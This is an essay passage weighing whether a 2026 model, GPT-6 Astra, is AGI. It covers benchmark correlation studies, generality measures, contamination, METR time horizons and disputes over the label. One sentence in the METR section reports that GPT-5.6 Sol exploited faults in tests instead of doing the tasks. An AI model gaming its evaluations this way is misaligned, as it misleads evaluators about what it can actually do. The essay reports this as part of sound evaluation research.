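Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the request and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts the results together. Each might be unable to produce the report alone. Companies and research institutes work similarly, and an institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler similarly argued that we should expect very advanced AI to take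 the form of many limited services.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" instead of a machine. It might have no clear arrival date and go unnoticed at first. The researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

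If they are right, requiring a single system could make people miss the general intelligence they are looking for. The objection is strong when the purpose is safety, the paper's subject. A network of agents that could run a company or attack a power grid would be just as dangerous if its abilities were spread over a thousand models.

It is less convincing as a reason to drop the condition from a test. A chess program, a translator and an Atari player don't become generally intelligent because the same company owns them. Something has to recognise what a new problem requires, divide it up and notice when the pieces don't fit together. In the financial example the first agent does this, and it has to be more general as the range of requests widens. Tomašev and colleagues reply that coordination may not need a central agent, since agents could buy skills from each other in a market. Human markets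 coordinate people who understand only their own part of the work, but those people are already generally intelligent, so markets are weak evidence about what narrow programs could do.

People may also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human help could make the idea trivial, but would still count a network as general intelligence in a weaker sense if it set its own goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. That limit seems sensible. A network could then take the same tests as a single model, as long as its members and rules were fixed beforehand and no engineer added a specialist for a task it had failed.

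## What passes on separate tests predict about other tasks

Supporters of the Metaculus question expect that any model able to pass four such different tests could also do many other things. Employers make a similar prediction when they hire a graduate with good marks in several subjects and expect them to cope with software that was on none of the exams. The prediction is usually right because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Whether it holds for AI depends on whether AI test scores are related in a similar way, and why.

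### Why people's scores go together

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the results of a small group of boys at a preparatory school. Their results in classics and French had a correlation of 0.83, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. English and mathematics correlated at 0.64, and even the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated with mathematics, at 0.45. Psychologists have since found that nearly all mental tests correlate positively, though often less strongly than in Spearman's data.

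Spearman's explanation was that every score has two parts. One comes from a general ability, g, that all the tests share, and the other is specific to the test:

score = (loading × g) + specific part

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on g. If the tests' specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56.

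Factor analysis calculates the loadings from the correlations. The loading for vocabulary, for example, is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), which is 0.9. With more tests, one factor rarely reproduces every correlation exactly, so researchers find the loadings that fit best and calculate how much of the variation in scores the factor accounts for. In this example, the factor accounts for about 65% of the variation, which is the average of the squared loadings.

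A general factor summarises correlations, and it doesn't have to correspond to one thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations appears if people have many small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a large sample of them, because any two tests will then share some abilities. On Thomson's account, the factor still helps predict results, but only on new tests that draw on the same pool of abilities.

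### The same analysis on language models

Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, treating each model as a test-taker. Scores on the different tests correlated positively, and the analysis produced a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on it, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

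They left open whether this factor is intelligence or achievement. Someone with more schooling will usually know more history and more chemistry without being any quicker to learn a third subject. Similarly, a model trained on more text may do better on all 12 tests because it has already learned more of what they cover. Achievement seems the safer interpretation, since most of these tests reward knowledge and skills a model could have learned in training. To find evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, researchers would need to include tasks new to every model.

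In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied a closely related method to the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, which they called general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. They also found that scores on simple question-and-answer tests could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions. This finding is the most direct support for the idea that passing some tests predicts success on others of a different kind.

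A practical problem with such analyses is that models from different years rarely take the same tests, because researchers drop a benchmark once everyone does well on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, connects them using models that took both an older and a newer test. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best fit this relationship:

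expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise above 50% as ability increases. Estimated ability rose in a fairly straight line over time, although the method doesn't use models' release dates.

Epoch publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index covers coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for AI agents, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

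The index assumes a common dimension by giving every model a single ability, so it can't prove that there is one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) provides better evidence. It built its own measure from a different set of benchmarks, and the two measures correlate at 0.95 across 118 model versions. If benchmark scores had little in common, indexes made from different tests would not agree so closely.

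### What a common factor can't establish

People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because they have had more practice. But when one person tries to type faster, they make more mistakes. A pattern across people can therefore differ from what happens within one person. The general factor in language models is a pattern across models, so it can't establish that GPT-6 Astra uses one general ability both to prove theorems and to fill in forms. To establish that, researchers would have to study the inside of a single model.

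The factor could also arise without shared ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. In language models, computing power may play the role that age plays in children. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, their components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A larger training run usually includes more legal text, code and mathematics, so it can raise all the scores together even if learning one subject doesn't help with another.

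A correlation of 0.95 across models of very different strength may be much less help in choosing between this year's best models, just as foot size is almost useless for predicting vocabulary among children who are all ten years old. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra's overall index at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's at 164. Astra leads on mathematics with a record 170 but scores 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering.

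Results on single tests can be even less consistent, so a model's score on one may be a poor guide to its score on another. In OpenAI's results, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly matches Astra on one programming benchmark, DeepSWE, with 73.8% against 74.1%. On another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores 19.1% and Astra scores 57.9%.

Developers built most models in these studies to be good at many things, so the usual correlations would be weak evidence of how a network trained only to pass the four tests on the Metaculus list would do on other tasks.

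### How much a system can do, and how evenly

A general factor also can't tell us how general one particular system is, because it describes a group. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that applies to a single person, animal or machine. It starts with a curve, ψ(h), which gives the system's chance of success on tasks of difficulty h. They calculate two numbers from it:

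Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality = 1 / √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Capability, the area under the curve, measures how much the system can do. The square root measures how gradually the system goes from succeeding to failing as tasks get harder. A system is more general if this change is abrupt, because it then succeeds at nearly every task up to its limit.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system does every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Another succeeds at half the tasks at every level, perhaps because it can handle words but not pictures. Both have a capability of 5. For the second system, the square root is √(50 − 25), or 5, so its generality is 1/5, or 0.2. For the first, it is √(25 − 25), or 0, so its generality has no upper limit. This measure matches the ordinary idea that a ten-year-old is more general than a chess program that can beat a grandmaster. It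 also doesn't lower a system's score for succeeding at hard tasks, as the formula by Dhar and colleagues does.

The measure works only if everyone agrees which tasks are difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 language models on 19 kinds of simple question. Across those kinds, the correlation between people's accuracy and the models' accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was among the models' weakest tasks, though people found it easy.

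If difficulty is measured by how often people fail, a model's success rate could rise with difficulty in places where it should fall, and its generality would be low. The same model would look much more consistent, and people would look erratic, if difficulty were measured by how often AI systems fail. The human scale seems right for claims that a machine is about as competent as a person, because those claims lead people to expect that it can do whatever a person finds easy. But that scale makes generality depend partly on resembling people, which Chen and colleagues would regard as unfair to machines.

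### How a good score can mislead

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test questions or something very close to them. This can happen without cheating, because people discuss popular tests online and developers collect much of the web. Exact copies are fairly easy to remove, but translated questions and blog posts that explain the solutions are much harder to find.

One check is to give the model new questions of the same kind. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Because models might have trained on material about older flaws, the company made a second version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so earlier exposure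 doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. Astra beat Sol on both versions, which suggests that the original test was a reasonable guide to which model was better, even though it was very poor at predicting how often either would succeed on new flaws.

Scores also mislead when a company chooses which ones to report after seeing the results. A company that has run fifty tests can announce only its best twenty. It can also run each test at several settings and report the highest score, and OpenAI's table gives the maximum at any reasoning effort. If scores vary a little by chance, the highest of several will usually be too high. The table does include tests on which Astra trails its rivals, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which Astra scores 57.2% with tools against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

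Critics select results too. When a new model comes out, they look for its silliest mistake and share it widely. A list of tests fixed years in advance, like the one in Metaculus's question, avoids both kinds of selection.

Even a new, secret and fairly reported test can measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. If a company tests applicants' teamwork with a written quiz, the scores may be accurate, but they probably reflect reading comprehension more than how someone behaves in a team.

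Deborah Raji and colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Researchers had come to treat ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as measures of general progress in vision and language. Raji and colleagues pointed out that each is a particular collection, assembled largely from whatever was available. They recommended using benchmarks to test specific abilities, not as evidence of general ones.

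They are clearly right about any single benchmark. Indexes made from different tests agree closely, which partly defends larger collections, because a flaw peculiar to one test shouldn't affect them all. But most benchmarks share some flaws. Their tasks are usually short and self-contained, with one correct answer that a computer can check. Two indexes could therefore agree almost perfectly and both be poor guides to other kinds of work.

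### Four of Astra's scores

OpenAI published results for Astra on several tests of quite different work. The table compares four of them with those of two other models.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check | 97.6% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
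| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete jobs on a desktop computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out professional tasks on a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Automate routine office work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

Each test has its own difficulty and way of marking, so the percentages don't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office work. A score of 41.4% on a very hard test can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. The OSWorld figure also includes marks for unfinished jobs, and comes from a version of the test that leaves out tasks requiring the internet. To say how uneven Astra is by human standards, researchers would have to give all four tests to the same group of people.

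Comparing models on the same test is safer. Sol beats Opus 5 by almost ten points in mathematics but loses to it on the other three tests, so the mathematics score alone would have put them in the wrong order for every kind of computer work in the table. Astra comes first on all four tests. We would expect both results if models differ in general ability but also have strengths of their own, because a small general advantage can easily disappear on a different kind of task, while a large one shows up on all of them.

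### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do. Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how often models fail at easy things. One of their questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers wrote each question with variations that changed names, the order of the information or the layout of a picture but kept the task equally hard. The final exam has 136 groups of four questions, or 544 in all. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

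| Model | One answer correct | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single answers, but averaged 86% when every answer had to be right. Differences between models also grew on this stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to more than 29 behind.

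The models rarely lacked the ability altogether. In every group of four near-identical questions, the best models could answer at least one. Failing one question did little to predict failure on the others, and most groups with a mistake had mistakes on only one question. A tester who tried one version and got the right answer could easily have missed the version that the model got wrong.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Extra reasoning did little to help with this. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42 points on mathematical questions but only 3 points on visual ones. The models can still be reliable at other tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the stricter measure for mathematical and rule-following tasks.

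The exam also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of the models they used for checking got it wrong at least once. Nearly all the models in the final results came out later, so the questions were not chosen to defeat them, but the exam still collects known weak spots. It is good evidence that models with top scores on hard tests can make mistakes on easy ones, but much weaker evidence of how often those mistakes occur in everyday use.

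### From one answer to a whole job

Most useful work takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of getting through 20 steps without one is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If errors at each step are independent, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish about 54% of 20-step jobs without a mistake, and about 5% of 100-step jobs. To finish 90% of the 20-step jobs without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

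Success over many steps depends heavily on whether mistakes are independent. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% of single answers right on Humanity's First Exam, so with independent mistakes it would have given sixteen correct answers in a row about 59% of the time. It actually did so 83.4% of the time, because it tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Such a system may be dependable on jobs that avoid its weak spots but nearly useless on others. The simple calculation also assumes that the system never notices a mistake. If it caught and fixed half of them, its success rate over 20 steps would rise from 54% to about 74%.

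METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models handle longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and measured how each model's success rate fell as the tasks took people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

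The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish much faster. It also averages over tasks whose individual outcomes are much more predictable than the average suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

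METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the test. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months.

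Faisal doesn't give a success rate for the working-week figure. METR's main measure is the 50% horizon, so the figure probably means that Astra would fail about half of such tasks. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the same ratio held for Astra, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about ten hours at 80%. This is a rough guess, but even ten hours is far longer than any task on the Metaculus list except possibly the Atari game.

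*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could plausibly make AI time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, although the rate of doubling hardly changed. Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

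Cheating can distort the result too. The horizon METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task.

A more basic limit is that METR's standard tasks come with full instructions and a clear measure of success. METR compares them to work given to a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project, and warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could do everyone's job. Results on its newer open-ended tasks support this warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

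*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam got the benchmark-based estimates by converting Epoch's index into METR's units, which adds uncertainty, and the companies measured different tasks in different ways. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain by measurement error alone. The gap fits the concern about construct validity, which is that the indexes may measure how well models do tidy tasks and be much less informative about untidy ones.

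### People make mistakes too

People are unreliable too, and anyone who counts these failures against a machine has to account for that. On the questions that made it into Humanity's First Exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is worse than most of the models. None of their mistakes came from faults in the questions. While the questions were being selected, one asked about an event that never happened, and three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

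People would also do badly on the stricter measure if their mistakes were independent. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person who has counted the mugs correctly once will usually do so again, but nobody tested people this way. The experts who took METR's tests also failed some tasks. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for their failed attempts would lengthen the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

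People's abilities are uneven too, and we don't expect anyone to work for a week without a mistake. As Chen and colleagues argue, general intelligence can't require perfection, so Astra's mistakes with pictures don't by themselves disqualify it.

The reply works less well as a defence of using a few tests to predict everything else. We have a lifetime's experience of the mistakes people make and have arranged work around them. Accountants check each other's sums, and pilots read from checklists. Knowing which abilities go together in people also helps much less when models find different things hard.

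Models may also give less warning than people do that an answer might be wrong. In the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative only 7% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 39% for Anthropic's. A person who isn't sure how many mugs are steaming is more likely to look again or say they are guessing, though the study didn't measure how often people do either.

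## Why people refuse the label after the tests are passed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Other specialists also refused to call Astra AGI, even though it had just scored 99.9%, with OpenAI's memory features, on games that ARC Prize had designed to be easy for people and hard for machines.

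People who refuse the label may be biased against machines. They may also have learned that a test was easier than it looked, mean something different by "AGI", or have money or a reputation at stake.

### What each side said

Brockman's main evidence was that Astra can operate a computer. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. He was vaguer about what this proved. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross most people's threshold for AGI. That is a forecast much like Legg's, about how people will use the word, and it could come true even if no one agrees on a definition.

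Huang gave even less evidence that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, after deleting a post that said 300,000. It was his second such announcement of the year. Sims notes in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that the first time, Huang had pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Neither the number of chips behind a model nor the number of people using it measures how many kinds of task it can do.

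Marcus was much harder on Huang than on Astra. In his first reaction to Astra, reproduced in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it impressive. He was delighted that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had long recommended. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

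Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that people had moved far too quickly from scores on particular tests to talk of a new era. The AGI Society pointed out that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI.

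Researchers who had worked on general intelligence for decades didn't agree either. Musser quotes Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, who thinks a truly intelligent system should learn much better than people do while having read far less. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas thought AGI had arrived years earlier, with language.

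The objections continued into October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This is a fair worry about benchmarks in general, but it doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, because Astra's near-perfect score there came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning.

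It is hard to say how common refusal is among experts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three-quarters of the AI researchers who responded thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about the future, and the survey came out a year and a half before Astra, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

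### Bias against machines

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*. Each time researchers solved a problem, the solution became part of whatever field used it, and AI was left with the problems it hadn't solved. Reading printed text was once a central problem in AI and is now a feature of office scanners. Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system does something, they tend to say it is just computation.

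Refusing the label is sometimes harmless. A bank that uses software to read cheques has no reason to call the software AI, even if nobody's view of intelligence has changed. The AI effect is a bias only if people think less of an ability *because* a machine has acquired it.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for something like this in experiments published in 2023. Some participants read about advances in AI and then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Compared with participants who hadn't read about AI, they gave higher ratings to the attributes that people regard as distinctively human rather than shared with AI. So reading about advances in AI can change what people consider essential to human nature.

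This is evidence that standards change, but it isn't quite evidence about AGI. Someone could decide that affection matters more to being human than arithmetic does and still call Astra intelligent. The experiments also don't show which ratings were more sensible. Someone who has just learned that a machine can write a decent essay has some reason to think that essay-writing isn't what makes us human.

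People can also be biased toward granting the label. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was alarmed at how readily people confided in it, although it did little more than turn their own sentences into questions. Musser points out that AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it. Anyone who suspects critics of protecting human pride should also suspect enthusiasts of being swayed by a machine's fluency.

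Bias is easiest to detect when someone asks more of a machine than they would of a person. Goertzel's first complaint about Astra looks like an example. If a new colleague could do everything Goertzel can do on a computer, but faster, we would consider the colleague extremely capable. His complaint about creativity is more serious, but plenty of generally intelligent people aren't especially creative, so he would need to say how much creativity he requires.

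### Tests that proved easier than they looked

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was a reasonable guess at the time, because the only good chess players were people, who had to plan, remember and judge, and nobody had shown another way to play well.

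In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could not talk about poetry or anything else.

People who had thought chess required general intelligence learned from Deep Blue that a machine could play it in a way that was no use for anything else. They had been wrong, and it would have been silly to call Deep Blue generally intelligent just to be consistent. They could still believe that chess takes intelligence in people.

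Something similar happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can interpret ambiguous pronouns. After language models passed 90%, Vid Kocijan and colleagues published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Kocijan's co-authors included Marcus, as well as Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque. They accepted the defeat but denied that machines had therefore acquired common sense. The schemas were a surrogate, an easily marked task used in place of an ability that is hard to mark, and the systems had mastered the task without reliably having the ability.

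The people who set the test were the ones explaining why passing it didn't count, but the evidence supported them. UNICORN had passed even the harder version without being able to hold a conversation.

In both cases, people were justified in changing their minds because there was something the winning system couldn't do. Chess is therefore a weaker precedent for refusing Astra the label than critics sometimes suppose. Deep Blue passed one test and could do nothing else, while Astra proves theorems, fills in forms and learns unfamiliar games. Most earlier tests were easier than they looked, which is good reason to suspect that ARC-AGI-3 was too. But a critic who wants to repeat the argument about Deep Blue has to find something Astra can't do that is comparable to poetry for Deep Blue.

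Walsh's remark about the eight-year-old is useful because he specifies where the failure would be. He is probably right, since Astra got some very easy picture questions wrong in Humanity's First Exam. But people got even more of them wrong, so an occasional silly mistake isn't enough. Astra would have to fail often at something almost every child can do.

### A word with several meanings

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that large technology companies use. Microsoft says AGI often means human performance at all tasks. Google defines it as being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. None of these definitions specifies which humans, so the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average of everybody.

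A definition can require a system either to match people or to exceed them, on all, most or some tasks, and "people" can mean any of those three kinds of human. That gives 2 × 3 × 3, or 18, possible standards before anyone defines a task. Astra could easily meet several of them and miss the rest.

When AI was far from meeting any of these standards, the differences between them hardly mattered, because they all gave the same answer. Similarly, some people date the start of spring from 1 March, some from the equinox and some from the first warm weekend. They all agree in January that it hasn't come and in May that it has, but in the middle of March they can disagree. If AGI is like this, we should expect more disagreement as systems improve, at least for a while, even if nobody changes their standard.

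Brockman seems to accept much of this. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once imagined a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who use the term now mean either what he would call superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness. Goertzel and other pioneers always expected machines to surpass the human level, which Goertzel considers "an arbitrary point", but they saw that as a step beyond AGI. Someone who uses one of these newer meanings will refuse Astra the label for reasons unrelated to generality.

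Johnson takes the objection about vagueness further. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. Her questions are excellent, but without a definition nobody can show whether Astra is AGI or not. The consistent position would be to decline to answer until someone says which definition they are using.

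Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, go further and would stop treating AGI as a milestone. They argued in 2025 that businesses and governments can learn almost nothing about what to do from a company's announcement of AGI, because no particular level of ability brings sudden effects on the economy or on safety. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable to everyone present. Fletcher and Khan similarly prefer to treat AGI as a contested area of research rather than as a line that the winning company can declare it has crossed.

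This seems right about announcements like Huang's. It is less convincing about carefully defined tests, since an employer would learn quite a lot from knowing that a system had passed Legg's, including the months-long search for gaps.

Vagueness also can't explain the whole dispute. Two people who differ only about a word should agree on what would happen if an office gave Astra a month of messy work. Marcus expects Astra to have serious trouble with such work, and many of its admirers evidently expect much less trouble. They would still disagree about this if they stopped using the term.

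### Money, contracts and reputations

Fortune reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, because Nvidia makes processors used for AI, and the belief that AGI is here, or close, is one reason people buy them. R&D World quotes Marcus calling spending on that belief "literally a trillion dollar bet". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang also promised 400,000 more of the processors when he declared AGI. R&D World also reports his concession that 100,000 AI agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

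On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Next Web infers from this contrast that the two companies judge the same model differently. That doesn't follow, because someone who believed that AGI had arrived might have even more reason to be cautious.

The label "AGI" used to have legal consequences for OpenAI. Its agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, limited Microsoft's rights to anything that counted as AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents that reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, and a later provision requiring independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

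An accountant can check a profit threshold, but it is an absurd definition of intelligence, because a sufficiently popular narrow product could meet it while a brilliant system that nobody paid for could not. It also gave both companies a stake in the answer, since OpenAI stood to gain from reaching the threshold and Microsoft from delay. Fletcher and Khan think such a clause could reward postponement and vagueness even if the technology stayed the same.

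A company's opponent can also have an interest in rating its technology highly. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, he claimed in his filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

By September 2026 the contractual trigger was gone. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the launch briefing in which Brockman said so and described AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that the word has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it. OpenAI no longer has a contractual motive to declare AGI early, which ought to make its claims more believable. But a declaration no longer has to survive an expert panel, and nothing happens if it is wrong, so it is weaker evidence than it would have been under the old agreement.

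Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. If OpenAI wanted to show that Astra meets the company's charter, the natural evidence would be performance on paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically valuable work. The omission may be innocent, since companies often change which tests they report, but it was strange on the day OpenAI announced the AGI era.

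Critics have interests as well. Marcus has long been known as a sceptic of the approach behind these models, and his reputation would suffer if they turned out to be generally intelligent. Consultants, by contrast, can profit from announcing AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says AGI is here and invites clients to book a guidance session about it.

A motive is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Huang's post would have been just as empty if his business had nothing to do with AI.

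### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

Critics who add a new demand after a system passes a test may be correcting a mistake or protecting a conclusion. It helps to check whether they stated the demand before the system passed, because a demand made up afterwards can always be fitted to whatever the system lacks. Stating a demand beforehand is better evidence of good faith than of truth, though. Hofstadter, for example, stated his expectation about chess almost twenty years in advance and was wrong.

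We should judge a new demand mainly by whether failing it predicts failures at other tasks. Deep Blue's narrowness mattered because it couldn't help people with anything except chess. But if someone refused to call a system intelligent because it had never been to school, and it then did every job as well as a graduate, its lack of schooling would not have predicted any failures.

It also matters whether ordinary people would meet the demand, as Chen and colleagues argue. A demand they wouldn't meet may still be a good requirement for superintelligence, or for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

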